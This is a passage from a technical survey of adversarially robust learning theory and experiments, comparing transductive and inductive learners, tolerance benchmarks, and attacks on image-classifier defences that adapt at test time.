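This dimension never exceeds the VC dimension d, because any set shattered in this sense is also shattered in the ordinary sense. Each x_i is a possible origin of its own z_i, so h gives x_i the label y_i.

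The new dimension can be much smaller than d. Suppose that all points, clean or perturbed, lie between 0 and 1, that γ = 0.1, and that the class contains every possible predictor, so the VC dimension is infinite. Shattering k points requires a hypothesis that gives them alternating labels, so their sets of possible origins cannot overlap. Each set is an interval of length 0.2, though the two at the ends can be as short as 0.1. Five such intervals fit without touching, but six do not, so the new dimension is 5.

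The relaxed dimension is therefore 5. The class places no restriction on the predictor, but with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the bound is still about 5.9%, because labels must stay constant around every input.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

In the agnostic setting, there may be no hypothesis that meets both conditions. The learner then computes two failure rates for each hypothesis:

- the share of training points with at least one possible origin that h mislabels;
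- the share of test inputs with at least one possible origin that h labels differently from the test input itself.

It chooses the hypothesis for which the larger of the two rates is smallest. Write OPT₂ for the smallest robust risk that any hypothesis in the class attains against the enlarged perturbation set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error on the perturbed test inputs is at most

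2·OPT₂ + O(√((d + log(1/δ))/n)),

where O(...) hides a constant factor.

The factor 2 arises because the learner's hypothesis can mislabel clean inputs and can also change its label between the clean and perturbed versions of an input. Some hypothesis in the class has both failure rates at or only slightly above OPT₂, so the learner's choice does too. Its error on the clean training points is then at most about OPT₂, and by ordinary VC theory so is its error on the clean test points. If the two kinds of failure affect different inputs, the total is about 2·OPT₂. For the best hypothesis in the class, both kinds count towards the same robust risk, so together they affect a share of only about OPT₂.

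Montasser and colleagues also state an agnostic bound with the relaxed dimension in place of d and a factor of 3. The last step of its proof is wrong. It replaces the term √(2 ln 2 · e(p)) with p, where p is essentially OPT₂ and e(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is its entropy. For p = 0.01, the term is about 0.33, so p is far too small to bound it. The same problem occurs for every positive p below 1/3, and from 1/3 upwards the bound is at least 1 and therefore trivial. The step also appears in Montasser's 2023 thesis. The bound with factor 2 does not depend on this step.

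### The enlarged benchmark

The enlarged perturbation set of x contains all clean points that share at least one perturbation with x:

U⁻¹(U)(x) = {x′ : U(x) and U(x′) overlap}.

The definition follows from how the learner works. The adversary can move x to any z in U(x), and the learner then looks for a hypothesis that gives every possible origin of z the same label. For balls of radius γ in ordinary space, some of these origins can be on the far side of z, up to 2γ from x, so the enlarged set is the ball of radius 2γ around x. A hypothesis is sure to meet the learner's conditions under every attack only if it labels this whole ball correctly.

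For general perturbation sets, the argument also needs every point to belong to its own perturbation set. The second condition involves the label of z̃_j itself, and z̃_j is one of its own possible origins only if it belongs to U(z̃_j). Otherwise, the search can fail even when OPT₂ = 0. The learner can avoid this by requiring h to give all possible origins of z̃_j the same label, then outputting that label. The rest of the proof stays the same.

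When every x belongs to U(x), OPT₂ is at least OPT_U. The difference can be large, as the following table shows for thresholds with γ = 0.1. In each case, labels are negative below 0.5 and positive above it. The last column gives the error that the theorems guarantee as n grows without limit.

| Clean inputs uniform on | OPT_U (radius 0.1) | OPT₂ (radius 0.2) | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
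| [0, 0.3] and [0.75, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 0.35] and [0.65, 1] | 0 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| [0, 1] | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the second row, a threshold at 0.5 is 0.15 away from the nearest clean input, so an adversary with radius 0.1 cannot cause an error. An adversary with radius 0.2 succeeds on the clean points from 0.3 to 0.35 and from 0.65 to 0.7. These intervals cover 0.1 of the total length of 0.7, or 1/7, and no other threshold does better. The realizable theorem therefore does not apply, and the agnostic one allows an error of about 29%.

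The adversary can stop the realizable version of the learner from finding any hypothesis by moving one test input up to about 0.45 and another down to about 0.55, which leaves no gap wider than 0.2 between the classes. Yet RERM, an inductive method, solves this problem easily. It can err only on clean points that lie between the training data and the inner edge of an interval, so its robust risk averages at most 2/(n + 1), or about 0.2% for 1,000 examples.

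In the third row, the guaranteed error of 0.8 is worse than the 0.5 that random guessing achieves.

The benchmark can even be 1 when OPT_U is 0. Suppose the clean points are the whole numbers, all labelled positive, and γ = 0.1. The class contains a single hypothesis, which is negative only at points 0.15 above a whole number. An adversary with radius 0.1 cannot reach these points, but one with radius 0.2 can move every clean point to one of them. Montasser and colleagues note that their learner fails on some classes of VC dimension 1 with OPT_U = 0 and OPT₂ = 1.

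Later work treats such a benchmark as a form of "tolerance". A tolerant learner faces perturbations of radius γ, but its benchmark is the best hypothesis against perturbations of radius (1 + α)γ, for some α > 0. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, point out that the 2021 benchmark corresponds to α = 1. They argue for tolerance on the grounds that users rarely care about the exact radius. This is reasonable if the two classes are far apart compared with γ, as in the first row of the table. But in the second row, whether the problem is realizable depends on the radius.

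### A proper learner where inductive ones must be improper

The 2021 learner is proper because it takes all its labels from a single hypothesis in the class. The 30-point class from 2019, on which proper inductive learners with only 10 training examples fail, shows why being proper is not a disadvantage for the 2021 learner.

In that class, every hypothesis labels all clean points positive but is vulnerable at 10 of them, and a proper inductive learner cannot determine which 10 points never occur.

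The transductive learner makes no errors on this class. To exploit a hypothesis's vulnerable point, the adversary must submit a perturbed input that the hypothesis labels negative. The same hypothesis labels the clean origin of this input positive, so the second condition rules it out. At least one hypothesis always remains, the one that is vulnerable only at the 10 points that cannot occur. The learner may still choose a hypothesis that is vulnerable at other points, but the adversary did not use those points in this batch.

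Proper inductive learners still face this difficulty under the easier benchmark. Montasser and colleagues state that the 2019 construction can be adapted to classes with OPT₂ = 0. Ashtiani and colleagues prove a more general version for balls in ordinary space. For any upper limit on the tolerance α, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper inductive learner can learn robustly with any tolerance up to that limit.

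For transductive learners in general, switching to the closest list of labels that the class can produce at most doubles the error in the realizable setting. The error can double even for thresholds. Suppose that four test inputs, in increasing order, have the true labels −, −, +, +, and an improper learner outputs +, −, +, +, which has one error. No threshold produces this list, but thresholds can produce two lists that differ from it in one label. One is the correct list, and the other is +, +, +, +, which has two errors. If the learner switches to the second, its error rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

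### What the result suggested in 2021

In their abstract, Montasser and colleagues describe the result as an "exponential improvement" over the best known inductive upper bound, but with a more restrictive benchmark. That inductive bound might not have been tight, and the two bounds used different benchmarks, so they did not show that the best TR is below the best IR for any particular problem.

Even so, the result made a real gap between inductive and transductive robust learning look plausible. Montasser and colleagues called the only known inductive method for general classes "completely intractable", while the transductive method can be stated as two conditions. Without an adversary, unlabelled test data give no advantage in the worst case, so any gap would have to come from the perturbations. Montasser and colleagues suggested that the learner can use a perturbed batch to find where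 it needs to be robust, and that being robust there may be easier than being robust everywhere.

They saw two ways the work could be useful. If the transductive setting was inherently easier, systems that process inputs in batches should take advantage of it. If not, ideas from the transductive analysis might help improve the inductive bounds.

For neural networks, they proposed adversarial training on both the labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs, so that the network robustly fits the training labels and keeps its predictions constant around each test input. The theorem does not guarantee that this works for a large network, because the bound exceeds 1 when the VC dimension is greater than the number of test inputs. The relaxed dimension might be smaller, but they did not estimate it for networks.

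Experiments from the same month also suggested that transduction can improve robustness. Chen and colleagues noted an "emerging interest" in transductive defences and broke several earlier ones. But they also found that adversarially retraining a model at test time, with fresh randomness, made it significantly more robust to the attacks they tried, a result they called somewhat surprising.

Montasser and colleagues left open whether a transductive learner could match OPT_U instead of OPT₂, and whether an inductive learner could achieve a similarly strong guarantee if it, too, only had to compete with OPT₂. Montasser's 2023 thesis still listed both questions as open. The 2026 results by Montasser and by Hanneke and Shaeiri resolved both with inductive learners that compete with OPT_U at a rate linear in d.

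## Attacks on models that adapt to their test inputs, 2021 to 2026

The 2021 theorem gives no useful bound for large neural networks, so the evidence about their transductive robustness comes from experiments. Researchers attack a defence that adapts to its test inputs and report its robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs it labels correctly.

### What an attack can show

TR contains a supremum over all joint perturbations of the test set, and an attack supplies only one of them. Whatever batch **z̃**\* the attacker finds,

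(1/m) Σᵢ 1{A(**x**, **y**, **z̃**\*)(z̃\*_i) ≠ ỹ_i} ≤ sup_{**z̃** ∈ U(**x̃**)} (1/m) Σᵢ 1{A(**x**, **y**, **z̃**)(z̃_i) ≠ ỹ_i}.

The measured error is a lower bound on the worst error for that test set, so the reported robust accuracy may be too high but not too low. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, make the same point about fixed models and warn that weak attacks can give a false sense of security. The estimate also has sampling error, because TR is an average over training and test sets and an experiment usually has one of each. With 1,000 test images, which is common in this work, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

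An attack can therefore refute a claim of robustness but cannot establish one. Comparisons between defences are also uncertain. If an adaptive defence keeps 54% accuracy under attack and a fixed network keeps 45%, both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the true values could be in the opposite order. Attacks on fixed networks are more mature, so the 45% is probably closer to its true value, and such comparisons tend to favour the adaptive defence.

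### Attacking a model that retrains on the attack

Against a fixed network, the attacker can work on each image separately and follow the gradient of the loss. If the defender retrains on the attacked batch, changing an image also changes the network that will label it. To compute an exact gradient, the attacker would have to differentiate through the whole training run, which Chen and colleagues considered far from feasible in June 2021. The attacker also cannot reproduce the final network exactly, because the defender's randomness is private.

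Their first attempt, the fixed-point attack, alternates between finding a batch that fools the current model and simulating the defender's retraining on that batch to get the next model. After several rounds, the attacker keeps the batch that caused the most errors in the model trained on it. The attack can fail because a batch that fools the old model may not fool the new one, as in this invented example with three possible batches, where the entries are error rates.

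| | Batch a | Batch b | Batch c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on a | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model trained on b | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model trained on c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The attacker starts with the model trained on batch a and chooses batch b. The defender retrains on b and makes no errors, so the attacker switches to a, and the defender again makes no errors. The attack alternates between a and b forever, and an evaluator would report 100% robust accuracy. But batch c causes an error rate of 0.4 even after the defender has trained on it.

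Chen and colleagues' stronger method, the greedy model space attack, looks for a batch that fools all the models from earlier rounds at once. One version maximizes the average loss over these models and the other maximizes the smallest loss. In the example, both versions choose c once they have seen the first two models. The idea behind the method is to solve

max_{**z̃**} min_{**z̄** near **z̃**} L(model trained on **z̄**; **z̃**),

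where L is the loss on the attacked batch with its true labels. Since **z̃** counts as near itself, the inner minimum is never more than the loss of the model trained on **z̃**. The value of this problem is therefore at most the value of the original one. The attacker gives up on batches that fool only the exact model they produce, which Chen and colleagues call "brittle" and expect to be hard to find.

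### The defences tested in 2021

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR10 when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. The first column of figures gives accuracy when the attacker made the perturbations on a fixed network and replayed them against the defence. The second gives the lowest accuracy under any attack that Chen and colleagues tried in their main experiments. The first three defences were in the June paper and the last two in the October paper, though the 44.3% figure also comes from the October paper.

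| Defence | Replayed attack | Strongest attack | Comparable fixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime masking and cleansing | 71.7% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Domain adaptation | 54.3% | 0.08% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with representation matching | 60.7% | 53.5% | 41.1% |
| DENT | 59.5% | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| Retraining with fresh randomness | 59.1% | 54.1% | 45.3% |

Runtime masking and cleansing, the 2020 defence that retrains the network on data near each test input, did worse than the adversarially trained network it started from. The drop in accuracy was larger on MNIST, where the defence scored 58.8% and the fixed network 87.7%. Wu and colleagues had also proposed an extended version for attackers who know the network's state after the previous inputs. Its accuracy on CIFAR10 was 81.5% under Wu and colleagues' own attack and 23.5% under the model space attack.

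Even this attacker was weaker than the adversary in TR. It attacked 1,000 images in sequence and chose each perturbation to cause an error on that image, whereas the adversary in TR could also perturb early images to make the network misclassify later ones. The true transductive accuracy may therefore be well below 39.6%.

The domain-adaptation defence trains a new network on the labelled training data and the unlabelled attacked inputs, and pushes it to represent the two in the same way. In June, the fixed-point attack cut the defence's accuracy to 8.6%. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in October, the defence kept 54.0% accuracy under the fixed-point attack but only 5.5% under the model space attack. If the October experiment had used only the fixed-point attack, the defence would have seemed robust.

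Representation matching combines the same idea with adversarial training. It outperformed adversarial training alone by about 12 points but required a lot of computation.

The October paper instead reports a simpler defence, which adversarially trains a new network from scratch after the attack. Chen and colleagues attacked ten networks trained with independent randomness, then trained an eleventh and measured its accuracy on the same perturbed images. The attacked inputs play no part in training the eleventh network, so the gain from 45.3% to 54.1% comes from hiding the training randomness from the attacker. An inductive learner that hid its randomness could gain as much. The deterministic definition of TR has no randomness to hide, so by that measure the defence has no advantage over a fixed network.

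Wang, Ju and colleagues introduced DENT (defensive entropy minimization) in 2021. For each input, DENT adjusts a small set of scale and shift parameters to make the network's prediction more confident, while keeping the predictions in a batch spread over many classes. It resets the parameters before the next batch. DENT was 78.8% accurate when attacked directly with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks on fixed networks. Its accuracy fell to 64.4% on perturbations that AutoAttack had generated against the underlying network, and to 59.5% on perturbations designed to make that network confidently wrong. The underlying network alone had 58.0% accuracy. Across seven underlying networks, DENT's final advantage over the network alone ranged from −0.6 to 2.4 points.

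The attacker could do still better by choosing the order of the images. Chen and colleagues collected up to 256 attacked images, sorted them by label and submitted them in batches. DENT then did worse than the fixed network in all seven cases, by 2.5 to 7.7 points, probably because it spreads its predictions over many classes even when the batch contains only a few. The adversary in TR cannot choose the order, since it can only perturb a random test set.

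Chen and colleagues also tested URejectron, an unsupervised version of Goldwasser and colleagues' abstaining learner. It trains a second network to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, and rejects the test inputs that this network can distinguish. On photographs of traffic signs, it worked as intended against one standard attack. A different attack made almost invisible changes to the images, which the second network then accepted and the classifier mislabeled. Both attacks targeted only the classifier, not the rejection rule. URejectron also rejected all slightly brightened images, although the classifier labeled 98.9% of them correctly.

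Neither failure contradicts the 2020 theorem. The theorem does not rule out the first because it requires a class of small VC dimension and an exact search for the hypothesis that disagrees most, and a trained network provides neither. It does not rule out the second because it limits only the rejection of clean inputs.

### Defences that adapt to one image at a time

Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that run an optimization for each test input. Some alter the image before passing it to a fixed network, and others alter the network or its internal values. The attacker knew the network, any auxiliary networks and the procedure, but not the defender's random draws. The table shows six of the nine, again on CIFAR10 with changes of up to 8/255.

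| What the defence does | Originally reported | Re-measured | Underlying network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer based on a stable differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Alters the image to raise the loss for all classes at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the first prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Alters the image until two modified copies get similar predictions | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
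| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Restores an image's natural structure by contrast with other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

Four of the nine defenses made the underlying network less robust, and all nine slowed prediction by a factor of 2 to 518.

The figures were inflated partly because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when it fails to cause an error. Researchers who ran it against a robust network and replayed the output on a defence were therefore testing mostly on unaltered images. The differential-equation defence had an accuracy of 60.9% under this test, but 52.2% when researchers replayed the highest-loss perturbations, whether or not these had caused an error on the first network.

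Most of these defences label each image without using any other test input. If such a defence makes no random choices, the identity for test sets of one point implies that it is a fixed predictor, however much computation it does per image. The relevant risk is then IR.

The last defence in the table is an exception because its released code contrasts each image with other attacked images from the same batch. Croce and colleagues attacked it in batches of 50 instead of the original 512 to fit the experiment on one GPU. They said the smaller batches might weaken the defence.

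A more recent defence that also handles one image at a time did better. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift an image by a few pixels in every direction, pass each copy through the network, realign the internal features and average them. Under a combination of attacks on CIFAR10, an adversarially trained network kept 45.9% accuracy without the defence and 53.7% with it. When the attacker could use the gradients of every shifted copy, accuracy fell only to 51.0%. The network's weights stay fixed and its output for one image doesn't depend on any other input, so the improvement is in inductive robust risk. Lao and colleagues report 49.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but no figure for a version of AutoAttack adapted to the defence.

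### Rejection combined with transduction

Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that abstaining is necessary when the adversary may submit arbitrary inputs. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, asked what abstaining adds when perturbations are small. They count an error when a learner accepts an input and mislabels it, or rejects an input that the adversary left unchanged. They do not count rejecting a perturbed input as an error.

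Their theorem combines the 2021 transductive learner with Tramèr's conversion, which turns a predictor h into one that rejects every point within γ/3 of h's decision boundary. Suppose the adversary moves a clean point x̃ to z̃, at most γ away. Let q be the point one third of the way from x̃ to z̃, and suppose h labels q correctly and gives the same label to everything within γ/3 of q. The balls of radius γ/3 around q and z̃ share at least one point, so if h is constant on the ball around z̃, it labels z̃ correctly. If h is not constant there, the converted predictor rejects z̃, which does not count as an error.

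So h only needs to do well at the points q, which are γ/3 from the clean inputs. The 2021 argument then gives the same error bound, and a suitable h exists whenever some hypothesis has zero robust risk at radius 2γ/3, instead of 2γ.

The learner sees z̃ but not q. Since q could be anywhere within 2γ/3 of z̃, the learner searches for an h that is constant within γ/3 of every such point, and so within γ of z̃. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this search may find nothing. In the earlier threshold example, with γ = 0.1 and a gap from 0.35 to 0.65, the adversary can block the search in the same way it blocks the 2021 learner, even though a threshold at 0.5 that rejects inputs within 0.033 of it would make no errors.

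The stricter search also means that the converted predictor never rejects a test input, because an h that is constant within γ of every test input is also constant within γ/3 of it. The predictor gives the same labels as h, and h meets the condition that the 2021 learner places on test inputs, so the 2021 bound already covers every such h. For perturbation sets that are balls, the learner in the theorem therefore gains nothing from the option to reject. A gain would require a way to find a hypothesis that is suitable at the unseen points q.

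The practical version trains a network adversarially on the training data and the test inputs, much as Montasser and colleagues had proposed, and then rejects inputs near the decision boundary. Palumbo and colleagues adapted the model space attack to this defence by searching for points that the network would accept but mislabel. The attacker knew everything about the defence except its private randomness.

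On CIFAR10 the defence scored 73.9%, compared with 14.5% for URejectron. The version of the model space attack that ignored rejection had given the defence 85.3%, overstating its robustness by more than 11 points. Palumbo and colleagues compare the 73.9% with 66.6%, then the best result for a fixed network without rejection, but the two scores measure different things because the defence's score counts rejecting a perturbed input as a success. The defence rejected 20.8% of the inputs, so it may have accepted and correctly labelled as few as 53.1%.

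Palumbo and colleagues also removed the components of the defence one at a time:

| CIFAR10 robust accuracy | Trained on test inputs | Not trained on test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| With rejection | 73.9% | 72.5% |
| Without rejection | 51.6% | 51.6% |

Without rejection, the case that TR describes, training on the test inputs made no difference on CIFAR10 and lowered accuracy on MNIST from 93.5% to 90.0%. A fixed adversarially trained network scored 44.8% on CIFAR10, about 7 points below the retrained models. That gap probably comes from retraining with private randomness, as in the October 2021 experiment.

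### Inputs that cause errors on other inputs

Using the test batch can also do harm. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal values by their mean and spread. If a network computes these statistics from the test batch, or updates its weights on that batch, one input can change the label of another, as in Rule B. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, credit Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) with showing that malicious inputs can exploit this to affect predictions on benign ones. Koziak and Guo also describe a defence by Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), which replaces the batch mean with a median to limit the influence of a few malicious inputs.

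TR covers this kind of harm because it counts errors on all inputs in the batch, including those the adversary chose not to alter. An attacker who controls only some of the inputs is weaker than the adversary in TR if it must respect the same perturbation sets. If it may submit any input, it is stronger in that respect.

Koziak and Guo's experiments give some indication of the size of the effect. They trained networks on three styles of image and tested them on a fourth, with and without Tent, a method that updates the network on each test batch to make its predictions more confident. These are the accuracies on photographs:

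| | No inputs attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 95.0% | 77.4% | 59.3% |
| With Tent | 95.9% | 60.5% | 40.8% |

For a fixed network, an attack on one input cannot affect the prediction for another, so the middle figure should be close to the average of the other two. That average is 77.2%, and the measured value is 77.4%. For Tent, the average is 68.4%, about 8 points above the measured value. Attacked inputs that cause errors on clean ones would produce such a gap, although the figures do not show which inputs account for the extra errors. Tent's results also vary by several points between runs, and there is no such gap on paintings.

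Koziak and Guo's own defence makes four randomly altered copies of each image, for example by blurring or rotating it. It compares the network's internal features across all five versions and drops the version whose features match the others least. It then averages the predictions for the remaining four, giving more weight to those that match best, and the network updates itself on this average. When every input was attacked, the defence raised Tent's accuracy on paintings from 5.0% to 71.7%.

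The adversary in these experiments was much weaker than the one in TR. It made its perturbations in advance on a separate model trained on similar data, then replayed them. It did not know the deployed network's parameters, and it could not compute gradients through the updates or control the order of batches. Koziak and Guo instead let the attacker average its gradients over random copies made by the defence. With four copies per step, accuracy on paintings fell to between 6% and 9%. They describe a fully adaptive attacker as an open challenge for such defences.

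## Inductive learning reaches the same rate, 2022 to 2026

Neither experiments nor the theory of 2021 could settle whether seeing the attacked batch makes robust learning easier. The best inductive bound contained the product d·d*, which can be exponential in d, while the transductive bound contained only d. Two papers in 2026 proved that an inductive learner does not need the extra factor d*, confirming a conjecture from 2022.

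### Labelling one perturbed point at a time

A transductive learner for a single test point is also an inductive learner, because its predictions on all possible inputs form a fixed predictor. So a good rule for labelling one perturbed point z is enough for inductive learning. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives a nearly optimal rule by extending the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1994 for learning without an adversary.

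The 1994 graph applies when the learner has n points and knows the labels of all but one. Dughmi explains that the graph has a node for every labelling of the n points that the class can produce, and an edge between any two labellings that differ at a single point. The learner faces a choice only when the known labels fit both ends of an edge. A learning rule therefore amounts to an arrow on every edge, pointing to the labelling the rule picks. If the true labelling is v, the rule errs on exactly the hidden points whose arrows lead away from v. When the hidden point is random, the error is the number of arrows leaving v, divided by n.

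For a class of VC dimension d, the arrows can be chosen so that at most d leave any node, which gives an error of at most d/n. With thresholds, for example, n points have n + 1 possible labellings, which form a chain. If all arrows point the same way along the chain, at most one leaves each node, so the error is at most 1/n.

An adversary breaks this method because the graph depends on the test point. The learner sees z instead of x, and different perturbations of x produce different graphs, whose arrows may lead to different labels. The learner makes a robust error if it predicts the wrong label for any point in U(x).

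Montasser and colleagues replaced these many graphs with a single global one. Its nodes are all datasets of n labelled examples that some hypothesis in the class labels without robust errors. An edge joins two datasets if they share n − 1 examples, their remaining examples have opposite labels, and the adversary could turn either of those two examples into the same point z. The graph and its arrows are fixed before any data arrive. To label z from n − 1 training examples, the learner does the following:

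1. It lists every clean example (x, y) that the adversary could have turned into z, and keeps those that some hypothesis can label robustly together with the training data.
2. If all the remaining candidates have the same label, it outputs that label.
3. If both labels occur, every positive candidate has an edge to every negative one. The learner looks for a candidate whose edges all point towards it and outputs that candidate's label. If there is none, it outputs "positive".

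The error again depends on outgoing arrows, but here Montasser and colleagues count the examples in each dataset that have at least one. If an example has none, the learner labels all of its perturbations correctly when it trains on the rest of the dataset. The inductive risk with n − 1 training examples is therefore at most the largest such count divided by n.

The optimal learner uses the arrows that make the largest count as small as possible. Its worst-case error with 2n − 1 training examples is at most four times the best that any learner can guarantee with n. The proof turns any learner A into a set of arrows. For each dataset of 2n examples, it trains A on n random draws from the dataset and checks how often A makes a robust error on each example when the draws miss it. If A errs on an example less than half the time, all edges belonging to that example point towards the dataset.

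These instructions never conflict. Two datasets joined by an edge differ in only one example, so when the draws miss that example, A receives the same training data from both. A therefore cannot label z positive more than half the time and also negative more than half the time. If A has worst-case error e, at most 8ne examples in any dataset have outgoing arrows. The best choice of arrows also meets this bound, so the optimal learner's error is at most 8ne/(2n) = 4e.

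This theorem guarantees that the learner is close to the best possible, but it doesn't establish how good the best possible is. To quantify that, Montasser and colleagues defined a complexity measure, the largest n for which the graph has a finite part where, however the arrows are drawn, some dataset has at least n/3 outgoing examples. A class is robustly learnable exactly when this measure is finite, and the number of training examples needed for a robust risk of ε is the measure divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors.

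The measure depends on U as well as on the class. If the adversary may replace any input with any other, the measure is at most 1, even for the class of all predictors. In general, the best upper bound Montasser and colleagues could prove was d·d* up to logarithmic factors, which they derived from the 2019 learner. They conjectured that the measure is at most a constant times d for every perturbation set. A proof would give inductive robust learning a bound linear in d.

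### Learners that know the perturbation sets only on the training data

The 2022 learner and the 2021 transductive learner both work back from a perturbed test input to its possible origins, which requires access to U everywhere. Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it has access to the perturbation sets of its training examples only. The 2019 learner and adversarial training are both local. Montasser and colleagues proved that local learners can fail on problems that non-local learners solve without any data.

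In the example, each positive clean point is paired with a negative one, and a third point lies between them. For each pair, a coin toss decides which of the two clean points the adversary can move to the middle. The class contains every labelling of the middle points, and all its members label the clean points correctly. A learner that knows U can tell which clean point the adversary could have moved to each middle point, so it makes no errors.

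A local learner has to guess the label of the middle point unless its training data include a member of the pair. With 3n pairs and n training examples, at least two thirds of the pairs are missing from the data. For a test point from a missing pair, the adversary can reach the middle with probability 1/2, and the learner's label there is wrong with probability 1/2. The robust risk, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6.

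This result suggested that good inductive learners would have to use the perturbation sets at test time. But the class in the example has infinite VC dimension, since it can label the middle points in every possible way. The result left open whether local learners also do badly on classes of finite VC dimension.

### Competing against a larger perturbation set

Another line of work used the tolerant setting, in which the benchmark is the best hypothesis at the larger radius (1 + α)γ. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022) introduced this setting and gave an algorithm whose bound is linear in both d and the doubling dimension of the input space. In ordinary space, this dimension is proportional to the number p of coordinates.

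That algorithm relied on compression and was complicated. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) gave a simpler, proper learner for hypothesis classes that meet a regularity condition, such as bounded linear classifiers. In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues found a simple learner that needs no such condition. In the realizable case, it runs RERM with the larger radius to get a hypothesis h, then labels each input z with the majority label h assigns within the ball of radius αγ around z.

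The smoothing in the second step turns a rare vulnerability into one that the training data can reveal. Suppose the smoothed predictor errs at some z within γ of x. Then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z, which lies inside the ball of radius (1 + α)γ around x. So h is wrong on at least a fixed fraction of the larger ball, and a finite set of points in that ball is enough to detect this. With finite perturbation sets, uniform convergence holds and RERM works. The number of training examples is, up to logarithmic factors,

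(d (log d + p log(1 + 1/α)) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of coordinates, p, has replaced the exponential term. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, so p log(1 + 1/α) is about 2,100 when α = 1, which corresponds to the benchmark of the 2021 transductive learner. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) extended tolerant learning to arbitrary metric spaces, with a bound that depends on how many balls of radius αγ are needed to cover the space. The 2021 transductive bound has no such term. Even with the same relaxed benchmark, the known inductive guarantees were still weaker.

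### A majority vote of robust learners

In August 2026, Montasser proved a linear bound without tolerance. The learner combines RERM with bagging, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, which trains many predictors on random resamples of the data and takes their majority vote:

1. Choose a number t at random from n/4 to n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
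3. Run RERM on these draws.
4. Repeat the first three steps N times, with N of order d* + log(1/δ), and output the majority vote.

In the realizable setting, for every perturbation set, the vote has robust risk of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

Since RERM on its own can fail at every sample size, it is not obvious why voting should help. The reason is the order of a supremum and an expectation. Let f_S be the predictor that RERM chooses from a random sample S, and compare two quantities:

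common-attack error = E_{(x, y)} sup_{z ∈ U(x)} E_S 1{f_S(z) ≠ y},

separate-attack error = E_{(x, y)} E_S sup_{z ∈ U(x)} 1{f_S(z) ≠ y}.

The separate-attack error is the inductive robust risk of RERM. It lets the adversary choose a new z for every predictor, and it can stay above a constant however large the sample is. In the common-attack error, the adversary must use a single z per test example against the predictors from all samples. Montasser shows that this error is of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

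The 30-point class from 2019 shows how far apart the separate-attack and common-attack errors can be. Only 20 of its 30 clean points can occur, all of them positive. Every hypothesis is vulnerable at 10 clean points, and no two hypotheses share a negative point. If each sample contains 10 different points, the worst hypothesis RERM can choose is the one vulnerable at exactly the 10 possible points missing from the sample. If it always chooses that one, each predictor has a robust risk of 1/2, so the separate-attack error is 1/2. But there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 points from 20, and each leads to a different hypothesis. Any single z causes an error in at most one of these predictors, so the common-attack error is 1/184,756 and a majority vote of the predictors makes no errors.

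The general proof uses a function φ, chosen independently of the sample, that assigns to each clean input x one of its perturbations. The predictors that label x with f(φ(x)), for f in H, form a class of VC dimension at most d. In the realizable setting, RERM's output f_S makes no robust errors on the training data, so f_S(φ(x)) is correct for every training input x. The predictor that labels x with f_S(φ(x)) therefore belongs to this class and fits the training data perfectly, so classical theory bounds its average error by order (d/n) log(n/d).

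This bound holds for every φ, including one where φ(x) is the perturbation that fools the largest share of predictors or comes arbitrarily close to doing so, so it covers the common-attack error. The same argument does not work for the separate-attack error, because the best z depends on S and no single φ can represent it.

A majority vote can err at z only if at least half of the predictors err there. A vote over RERM predictors from all possible samples would therefore have a robust risk of at most twice the common-attack error. The learner has only one sample, so it resamples from it. To bound the error on new examples, Montasser removes each example from the data in turn and tests the vote on it. In n − 1 draws with replacement from n examples, a given example is missing with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 1/e (about 0.37). The predictors that did not see the example therefore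 err at any given perturbation of it at most e times as often as the predictors overall. The conversion increases the error bound by only a constant factor, and a sharper version of the classical bound removes the logarithm.

The dual VC dimension d* now affects only the number of predictors in the vote. A vote over N random resamples has to approximate the vote over all resamples at every z simultaneously, and N of order d* is enough. The 2019 learner made about nᵈ calls to RERM. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 10⁴⁰ calls, whereas d* is at most 2,047. The calls on the random resamples are also independent, so they can run in parallel.

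Montasser's learner is local because RERM uses only the perturbation sets of the training examples. The failure of local learners in the 2022 example therefore does not carry over to classes of finite VC dimension, at least for the worst-case rate. An inductive learner can achieve that rate without reasoning back from a test input.

### The counting proof of September 2026

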